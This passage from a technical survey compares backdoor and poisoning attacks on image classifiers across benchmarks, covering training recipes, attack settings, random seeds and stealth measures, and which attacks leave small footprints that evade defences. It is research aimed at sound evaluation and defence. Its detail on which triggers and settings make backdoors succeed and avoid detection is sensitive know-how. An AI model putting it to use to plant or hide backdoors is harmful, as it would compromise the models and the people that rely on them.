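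| Method | Original recipe, ResNet-18 | Tuned from CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 4% | 16% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 100% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 80% | 2% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 18% | 25% |

With the network held fixed, three of the four methods do slightly better in transfer learning, but Clean Label Backdoor collapses. Its original recipe trains the whole network from scratch on poisoned data, so early layers can learn to detect the patch. In transfer learning, the network has already learned its features from clean images and may respond too weakly to the patch for a little fine-tuning to create a backdoor.

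Clean Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor show one of the clearest reversals between two real backdoors. Clean Label Backdoor leads by 62 points when each attack is tested with the recipe it was designed for, but trails by 23 points when both are tested with the same transfer recipe. The first comparison isn't like for like, because Hidden Trigger Backdoor's own recipe already tunes only the last layer. The reversal therefore shows how much an attack's performance can depend on the recipe in its original paper.

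Bullseye Polytope, a triggerless method, shows a similar gap in the shared benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate, it succeeds in 85% of trials when the victim freezes a network that the attacker knows, but in only 2.33% when the victim trains from scratch, because training changes the features that the poison was computed for.

### Tuning the model after the attack

In TrojanZoo, by contrast, transfer learning means that the victim tunes an already backdoored model on clean data. Pang and colleagues compared tuning only the final classifier with tuning every layer, and also replaced the final layer with other kinds of classifier. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the victim moved a model from the ImageNet subset to CIFAR-10. That test used an opaque trigger, while the other columns use a trigger with an opacity of 0.2.

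| Attack | No tuning | Final layer tuned | All layers tuned | Support vector machine | Random forest | ImageNet to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 10.0% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 14.3% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% | 82.9% | 81.1% | 26.9% |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 11.0% |
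| BadNets | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 77.0% |

Tuning only the final layer has little effect, because the layers that detect the trigger stay the same. Tuning every layer affects some attacks more than others. It erases TrojanNN's 19-point lead over BadNets and puts BadNets ahead, 30.4% to 27.1%, though that gap is too small to call BadNets the better attack.

BadNets also overtakes Reflection, both after full tuning and with either replacement classifier. This reversal depends on Reflection's starting score being 79.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives that score as 52.1%, which would put BadNets ahead from the start.

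The reversal is much larger after the move to another dataset. BadNets leads TrojanNN by 50 points, while Latent Backdoor, Reflection and IMC are so close to the 10% floor that their order is not meaningful.

Latent Backdoor was designed to survive later tuning, but it does so only on the data it was trained on. Researchers who claim that an attack survives fine-tuning therefore need to state which layers the victim tunes and on what data. The direction of transfer also matters, and most attacks fail when the model is transferred from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Pang and colleagues suggest that features learned from complex images still work on simple ones, and carry the trigger with them, but that the reverse isn't true.

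Later tuning can also erase a ranking instead of reversing it. Truong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 poisoned with four triggers, then tuned it on a smaller clean set. Before tuning, faint stripes reached 90% attack success, a black square 74%, the same square in random positions 61%, and a faint overlay computed from the dataset 55%. Afterwards, all four were between 4% and 6%. With NasNet and the flower photographs, the square still reached 18% after tuning, so the amount of tuning that removes a backdoor from one network may not be enough for another.

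### Attacks that bring their own recipe

BadNets and Blended are sets of altered images, and researchers can train a model on them with any recipe. For WaNet and Input-Aware, the training procedure is part of the attack, so removing WaNet's training against other warps or Input-Aware's trigger generator would change the attack.

BackdoorBench gives WaNet and Input-Aware their own training settings, which differ from those for data-poisoning attacks in ways unrelated to the trigger. For data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues use cosine annealing, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero over 100 epochs. For WaNet and Input-Aware, they schedule the classifier's learning rate to drop in steps after epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Training on CIFAR-10 lasts only 100 epochs, so it ends before the first drop takes effect, which explains the constant learning rate that Xu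 and colleagues found in their audit. Training on GTSRB is even shorter, at 50 epochs.

Input-Aware may also train its classifier for fewer epochs than BadNets. It first spends 25 epochs training a network that decides where the trigger goes, and the supplement's formula for the amount of computation subtracts these from the total. That would leave 75 epochs for the classifier, compared with 100 for BadNets.

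WaNet could therefore score low in BackdoorBench because its trigger is hard to learn, because the model must also learn to ignore other warps, or because training ended too early. Ending training too early may help explain why WaNet ranks last on PreAct-ResNet18 in BackdoorBench but beats BadNets in every test by Doan and colleagues.

Giving every attack the same recipe would suit a study of which trigger a network learns most easily, but it would understate the threat from attackers who control training, because they can pick the best schedule. In a study of threats, each attack that relies on controlling training should have a schedule that works for it, and its results should be reported separately from those of attacks that only change the data. Running BadNets on WaNet's schedule as well would show how much of the gap between the two attacks comes from the schedule.

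### What BackdoorBench's fixed recipe leaves untested

The three main benchmarks have similar recipes. The table gives the settings that each lists for CIFAR-10, with BackdoorBench's column covering data-poisoning attacks and the last column covering training from scratch:

| Setting | BackdoorBench | TrojanZoo | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD | SGD | SGD |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
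| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 128 | Not listed | 128 |
| Epochs | 100 | 50, from a clean model | 200 |
| Initial learning rate | Not listed | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine annealing | Not listed | Divided by 10 after epochs 100 and 150 |

All three benchmarks use SGD with the same momentum (the fraction of each step carried into the next), so we can't tell from their agreement how the attacks would rank under Adam.

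Wu and colleagues keep the recipe fixed because, they argue, a separate search for every attack, network and dataset would need an enormous amount of computing, and the resulting ranking would have little practical use, since nobody could say in advance which settings to choose. In the extended benchmark, they again use only basic training settings and no additional techniques. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but the ranking for each combination of dataset, network and poison rate applies to only one recipe. The results don't show whether the rankings would change with another optimizer, a different batch size, stronger augmentation or half as many epochs.

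The number of epochs could matter especially for BadNets. If the network learns the BadNets patch late, a victim who stops training early may get a weak BadNets backdoor and a strong Blended one. Truong and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, which is common in practice but rare in backdoor benchmarks.

BackdoorBench also changes its training recipe with the dataset. It trains for 50 epochs on GTSRB, 100 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 200 on Tiny ImageNet, where it lowers the learning rate only when progress stalls. With 128 images per batch, that comes to about 15,000 weight updates on GTSRB, 39,000 on each CIFAR dataset and 156,000 on Tiny ImageNet. A network trained on Tiny ImageNet therefore gets about ten times as many updates in which to learn a trigger as one trained on GTSRB, so some of the differences that BackdoorBench attributes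 to the dataset may come from the length of training.

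## Attack tuning, random seeds and the choice of measure

The victim usually chooses the training recipe, but every attack also has its own settings, such as the size of a patch. Whoever runs a benchmark has to choose these settings, how many times to repeat each run, and what to measure. Any of these choices can change which attack ranks highest.

### How far one setting moves a score

In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues varied one setting for each of three attacks: the width of the BadNets patch, the frequency of SIG's stripes, and the density of the mask that places Input-Aware's trigger. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over five values of each setting, at a 10% poison rate:

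| Dataset and network | BadNets, 1 × 1 to 5 × 5 patch | SIG, frequency 1 to 5 | Input-Aware, density 0.032 to 0.096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 64.61–97.87% | 48.31–97.18% | 89.22–95.97% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 76.44–97.03% | 41.61–99.50% | 85.72–97.00% |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 92.25–97.49% | Not tested | 88.88–97.36% |
| GTSRB, VGG-19 | 89.01–96.40% | Not tested | 60.09–89.63% |

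BadNets and SIG score higher with every step from the smallest value to the largest. Input-Aware does not: on GTSRB with VGG-19, it scores 88.97%, 60.09%, 89.63%, 86.45% and 67.77% as the mask gets denser. Much of this may be variation between runs, because Input-Aware trains a new trigger generator each time. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the supplement lists two conflicting scores for the default density, 89.22% and 98.26%, which differ by more than the best and worst of the five densities do.

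Changing only SIG's frequency can reverse its ranking against BadNets. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, SIG scores 90.11% at frequency 3 and 97.16% at frequency 4, compared with 95.03% for BadNets with its usual 3 × 3 patch. At BackdoorBench's default frequency of 6, SIG scores 98.27%, which is higher than BadNets at every patch size.

Some rankings depend on such choices much more than others. On GTSRB, with both attacks at their default settings, BadNets beats Input-Aware on VGG-19 but loses to it on PreAct-ResNet18. If we pair each of BadNets' five patch sizes with each of Input-Aware's five densities, BadNets wins 24 of the 25 comparisons on VGG-19, losing only when a single-pixel patch is compared with Input-Aware's best score. On PreAct-ResNet18, Input-Aware wins only 14 of the 25.

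In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues varied the settings of more attacks and found that most are sensitive to one or two of them. Some settings have a threshold, near which a small change can turn a failed attack into a strong one. Label-Consistent's success rate drops sharply once the strength of its visible patch falls below 0.2 (the maximum is 1). WaNet depends mainly on the size of its warping grid, and TrojanNN on the number of neurons its trigger targets. A second setting affects these two attacks only after the main one passes a certain level.

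Attackers can also use a stronger trigger in testing than in training. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on Blended images at an opacity of 0.1 also responds to the pattern at 0.2 or 0.3. A model trained at 0.3 responds much less to fainter versions. Benchmarks normally use the same trigger in both phases, so most published scores don't include the gain from strengthening it in testing.

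A defence's settings can also change how attacks rank. Adversarial Neuron Pruning has a threshold that controls how many neurons it removes. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, BadNets has a success rate of 8.09% and Input-Aware 2.40% at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.6, BadNets falls to 0.07% and Input-Aware rises to 8.61%. The higher threshold also cuts the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 86.93% to 70.27%, so a defender would probably avoid it.

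### Whether to tune each attack

BackdoorBench mostly uses the same settings for an attack across every dataset, network and poison rate. If the paper that introduced the attack recommends a value, Wu and colleagues use it. Otherwise, they look for values that reproduce the paper's results under its original conditions, then apply those values everywhere else.

They argue against tuning each attack, partly because the search is resource-intensive and the best values are hard to know in advance. They add that most of the original papers give neither a rule for choosing values nor a sensible range. They also consider sensitivity to settings part of an attack's performance, which a ranking by best scores ignores.

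Fixed values can still favour some attacks over others, because the rule ties each attack to the conditions under which its inventors presented it. Values chosen for small images and a ResNet suit a CIFAR-10 benchmark, while values chosen for large photographs may suit it poorly. Some inventors will also have tuned their attacks more than others, and that difference carries over into the benchmark. A real attacker can train several models before choosing a trigger, so the default score may understate the threat.

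BackdoorBench also makes an exception to its rule by enlarging the BadNets patch on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues expect their broader findings about datasets, networks and poison rates to depend little on individual settings, but one of their own results is a counterexample. BadNets scores almost the same on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with its usual patch, but the gap between the two datasets is larger when the trigger is a single pixel.

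Tuned scores are more useful to a defender who wants to know the worst case, while fixed values are better for a researcher who needs a reproducible baseline. A fair tuned ranking would give every attack the same number of trial runs, on data that the final test doesn't use. It would also set the same limit on how visible the trigger may be, because otherwise BadNets could win by using a bigger patch. BackdoorBench has no such ranking, so we don't know how many attacks would change places.

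### The same attack in different suites

TrojanZoo's Targeted-Backdoor and BackdoorBench's Blended both cite the 2017 paper by Chen and co-authors, but they rank near opposite ends of their respective benchmarks. Targeted-Backdoor scores 11.5% on CIFAR-10 with a faint trigger, seventh of eight attacks. Blended scores 99.92% at a 10% poison rate and ties for first.

The two suites implement different ideas from the paper. Both triggers have an opacity of 0.2 in these results, but Blended changes all 1,024 pixels and Targeted-Backdoor changes only nine. Pang and colleagues also vary the patch's position during training so that the attacker can later put it where it looks natural, as with a pair of glasses over the eyes. The network must therefore learn to recognise a faint patch in any position.

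Targeted-Backdoor works well when the trigger is opaque. It scores 96.7% in the undefended baseline of TrojanZoo's defence tests, ahead of ABE at 95.3% and BadNets at 93.3%. Its low rank in the main comparison therefore reflects the faint trigger used there as well as the attack's design, and isn't evidence against Blended.

TrojanZoo gives conflicting scores for Reflection on CIFAR-10, with 52.1% in one comparison and 79.2% in four others. BadNets, TrojanNN, Latent Backdoor and IMC each have the same score in all five comparisons, so the basic setup appears to be the same.

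Chance is an unlikely explanation. Each score is an average over ten models, each tested on 100 images. If all 1,000 trials were independent, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points, and even large differences between the ten models would rarely produce a gap of 27 points. A different trigger might explain the gap, since Reflection selects its trigger from a pool of candidate images. Reflection is also unusually sensitive to trigger size. Pang and colleagues found that its success rate rose by more than 30 points as the patch grew from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5, while most attacks gained less than 10. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

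Attacks can rank differently even when studies use the same code. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, used BackdoorBench's code to run BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. At a 0.3% poison rate, BadNets reached 100% and Blended 94.8%. In BackdoorBench's own results, Blended led by 93.30% to 50.06%, even though the poison rate was higher, at 0.5%.

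A larger patch is probably not the reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the BadNets patch in the 2026 study changes an image's colour values by a total of 13.2 on average, or about 0.5 for each of the 27 values in a 3 × 3 patch with three colour channels. The networks and training recipes differ, and Tajalli and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, which may help if networks learn the BadNets patch late. BadNets also scored 100% at a 1% poison rate in tests by Min and colleagues, so BackdoorBench's low scores for this attack may be the exception.

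### Repeating the same run

BackdoorBench runs each combination in its main grid once, with the random seed set to 0. The seed determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Fixing it makes a score easier to reproduce, but another seed could give a quite different score. Repeating the defence tests with five seeds produced similar curves, but only for one network and one dataset.

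In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack's success rate often varies widely between repeated runs, which they attribute to the random choice of images to poison. TrojanZoo's averages over ten models are steadier, but most of its comparisons list only the average, so readers can't see how much the ten models differed.

Tajalli and colleagues trained four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, using five random seeds for each. The scores for BadNets, Blended and BppAttack varied by less than half a point, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Switching the target class from 0 to 1 or 2 changed each attack's score by less than one point.

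One run is therefore enough to rank some attacks but far from enough for others. If WaNet's scores roughly followed a normal distribution, a range of 36 points over five runs would suggest a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the average of five runs would still have a standard error of about 7 points. WaNet's 85.50% in BackdoorBench is within the range that Tajalli and colleagues observed. It is only 3 points below BadNets at the same poison rate, so WaNet's last place there could be due to the seed.

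Error bars based only on the number of test images leave out this variation. With 9,000 triggered images and a success rate of 95%, the standard error is 0.23 points. This measures the uncertainty in one trained model's score, but not how much scores vary between models trained with the same attack.

When attacks score near 100%, even the half-point variation of a stable attack can change their order. On CIFAR-10 at the higher poison rate, seven of the ten attacks in the 2026 study score between 98.5% and 100%, and four of those score exactly 100%. A benchmark should report these attacks as tied or compare them under harder conditions, such as a lower poison rate.

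A sound comparison of ranks would include:

- the trigger's size and opacity in training and testing, and the number of poisoned images as well as the poison rate
- how the researchers chose each attack's settings, and how many trial runs they allowed it
- every run's success rate and clean accuracy over at least five seeds, including runs in which the backdoor failed
- the average difference between each pair of attacks, with an interval that reflects variation between seeds
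- ties wherever that interval includes zero, and a rank correlation that corrects for ties

More seeds would help most for attacks such as WaNet, while BadNets and Blended may need only a few.

### Ranking attacks by the traces they leave

Success rate doesn't measure how easily someone could notice the backdoor. The extended BackdoorBench measures stealth by image quality. Wu and colleagues found small differences between clean and triggered images for most attacks, with Low-Frequency and Input-Aware among the exceptions. This measure covers only changes to the image, but a backdoor can also leave traces inside the network.

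In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues published a much broader comparison of these traces, which they call footprints. They tested ten attacks, four of which (BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BppAttack) are also in BackdoorBench's evaluations. The other six work as follows:

- **Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend** weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so that triggered images look more like clean ones inside the network.
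- **Narcissus** is a clean-label attack with a computed trigger.
- **Grond** is also clean-label, but its attacker controls training and prevents any part of the network from reacting too strongly.
- **DFST** uses a style filter as its trigger, and its attacker controls training.
- **DFBA** changes the weights of a finished model and needs no training data.

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with images reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. The main comparison used a ResNet-18 and poison rates of 5% and 0.3%. WaNet and BppAttack are hard to learn from so few poisoned images, so their lower rate on CIFAR-10 was 2%. Narcissus and Grond can poison only the target class, so their higher rate was 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet. DFBA has no poison rate. These settings gave 76 combinations of attack, dataset and rate, with one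 trained model for each.

The study measures footprints in the input, the features and the parameters. Input measures compare an image with and without its trigger, pixel by pixel or by how similar the two look. Feature measures test whether triggered images form a separate group in the network's internal features. Parameter measures test for channels, the separate filters in a layer, that react unusually strongly. They include TAC (trigger-activated change), which measures how much the trigger changes a channel's output, and UCLC (upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant), which measures how much a channel can amplify its input.

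Tajalli and colleagues also propose a measure that combines the two for each channel j:

TUPⱼ = (TACⱼ in the backdoored model / TACⱼ in a clean model) × UCLCⱼ

Dividing by the clean model's response corrects for triggers that change the image a lot. A channel scores high only if it responds unusually strongly to the trigger and can pass that response on. The study reports the average over the channels of the last convolutional layer.

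To rank the attacks, the researchers turned each measurement into a percentile within its dataset, then averaged the percentiles for each place. A value of 0 means the smallest footprint and 1 the largest. The table adds each attack's average success rate, calculated from the study's results for the same ResNet-18 models:

| Attack | Average ASR | Input footprint | Feature footprint | Parameter footprint |
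|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA | 100.0% | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| DFST | 99.9% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| BadNets | 97.6% | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | 92.4% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 91.4% | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Adap-Blend | 80.2% | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 75.0% | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| BppAttack | 66.9% | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | 60.5% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 31.8% | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

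BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. No attack is close to the smallest in all three. The researchers warn against ranking the attacks by strength from these results, because the attackers have different levels of access and some attacks had different poison rates.

### When two measures of stealth disagree

The order can reverse even between two measures of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch changes an image less than a Blended overlay does in L2 norm (2.84 against 4.92), but more in L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value (0.81 against 0.19). Holding both attacks to the same visibility limit would therefore favour one or the other depending on the measure.

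The same problem appears with measures taken inside the network. DFBA hides its backdoor in a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10 its TAC is 413, while no other attack exceeds 15, but its TUP is only 10.2, below BadNets at 16.2 and BppAttack at 21.0 with a 5% poison rate. TUP averages over all the channels in a layer, which dilutes a backdoor that sits in one of them.

The effect of lowering the poison rate on stealth also depends on the measure. When BadNets' poison rate on CIFAR-10 falls from 5% to 0.3%, one measure of how clearly triggered images separate from clean ones drops from 0.507 to 0.355. A second feature measure, which compares the two distributions, rises from 2.01 to 2.54, and TAC doubles from 3.90 to 8.03.

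Across all 76 combinations, the average rank correlation is 0.66 between two input measures and −0.24 between an input measure and a parameter measure. The negative value is uncertain, because its 95% interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07 when Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks to allow for the similarity between results from the same attack. They have stronger evidence that measures taken in the same place agree more than measures taken in different places, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.62 for the difference.

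Some measures also give unstable rankings across repeated training runs. For the four attacks with five seeds, the average Kendall's tau between seeds was 1.00 for TUP but −0.07 for UCLC, so UCLC ranked the four almost at random. UCLC still separated Grond from those four in every repeat, so it can detect a large difference even though it can't order attacks with similar values.

### Footprints on other networks

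The study repeated part of the comparison on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 and ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. DFST wasn't part of these tests, and DFBA has no transformer version, which leaves eight attacks on all three networks:

| Attack | ASR, ResNet18 | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
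| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 28.7% | 23.4% |

The ranking of attacks by feature footprint is similar on the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16 (tau = 0.73), but quite different on the transformer, ViT-Small (tau = 0.35 with ResNet18). The ranking by success rate changes by almost the same amount, with a tau-b, which corrects for ties, of 0.75 between the two convolutional networks and 0.31 between ResNet18 and ViT-Small.

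Tajalli and colleagues suspect that footprints change partly because some backdoors fail, and their results support this. WaNet and BppAttack have the smallest feature footprints on ViT-Small, where they barely work. If we leave both out and rank the other six attacks the same way, agreement between the ResNet18 and ViT-Small rankings rises from 0.35 to 0.79. Six attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but most of the disagreement comes from the two excluded attacks, which left little to detect because they failed.

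The transformer architecture may not be why they failed. ViT-Small was trained from random weights and reached a clean accuracy of only 80.6%. Doan and colleagues started from pretrained weights, and WaNet scored 99.98% on their ViT with the same dataset.

Parameter footprints can't be compared in the same way, because the study reports them for only three attacks on VGG16 and for none on the transformer. UCLC and TAC apply to the channels of convolutional networks, so the transformer has no results. The input footprint hardly changes between networks because it depends on the trigger.

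### Whether strong attacks are hard to detect

Attacks with high success rates usually leave larger traces inside the network. In the ten-attack table, tau-b between average success rate and footprint is 0.78 for the feature footprint, 0.39 for the parameter footprint and −0.07 for the input footprint. A strong attack can therefore be almost invisible in the image. In some settings, BppAttack and DFBA both reach success rates close to 100% with very small input footprints.

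Part of this pattern arises because the network never learned some of the backdoors, so they left little to find. Tajalli and colleagues checked this by removing all combinations with a success rate below 60%, then all those below 80%. BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond still had the smallest footprints in their respective places, but at the 80% cut-off Adap-Patch and Grond had only one combination left each, both on CIFAR-10.

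The researchers trained 14 more models for each of those two combinations. All 15 Grond runs and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs reached at least 80%. On two of three measures, Adap-Patch also had a smaller feature footprint than all 28 BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BppAttack models from the seed and target-class tests. But those models had a 5% poison rate and Adap-Patch had 0.3%, so the lower rate could explain some of the difference.

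Adap-Patch does less well when the attacks are compared at the same poison rate. With 0.3% poison on CIFAR-10, Narcissus has a higher success rate (98.9% against 92.2%) and is better on all three feature measures, by margins that range from slight to clear. Adap-Patch's lead in the overall feature ranking therefore doesn't hold in the one combination where it succeeds at least 80% of the time. Narcissus is a strong attack that leaves little trace in the features, but its trigger is very visible and is about three times as strong in testing as in training.

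A small footprint doesn't guarantee that an attack will evade a particular defence. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, then corrected for the dataset and each attack's original success rate. Attacks with small input footprints were generally better at evading defences that search for a trigger, those with small feature footprints at evading detectors of unusual images, and those with small parameter footprints at evading pruning and repair. No measure predicted success against all ten defences. A defender also couldn't calculate most of these measures in practice, because all except UCLC require clean images together with either the trigger or the poisoned training data. UCLC requires only the model's weights.
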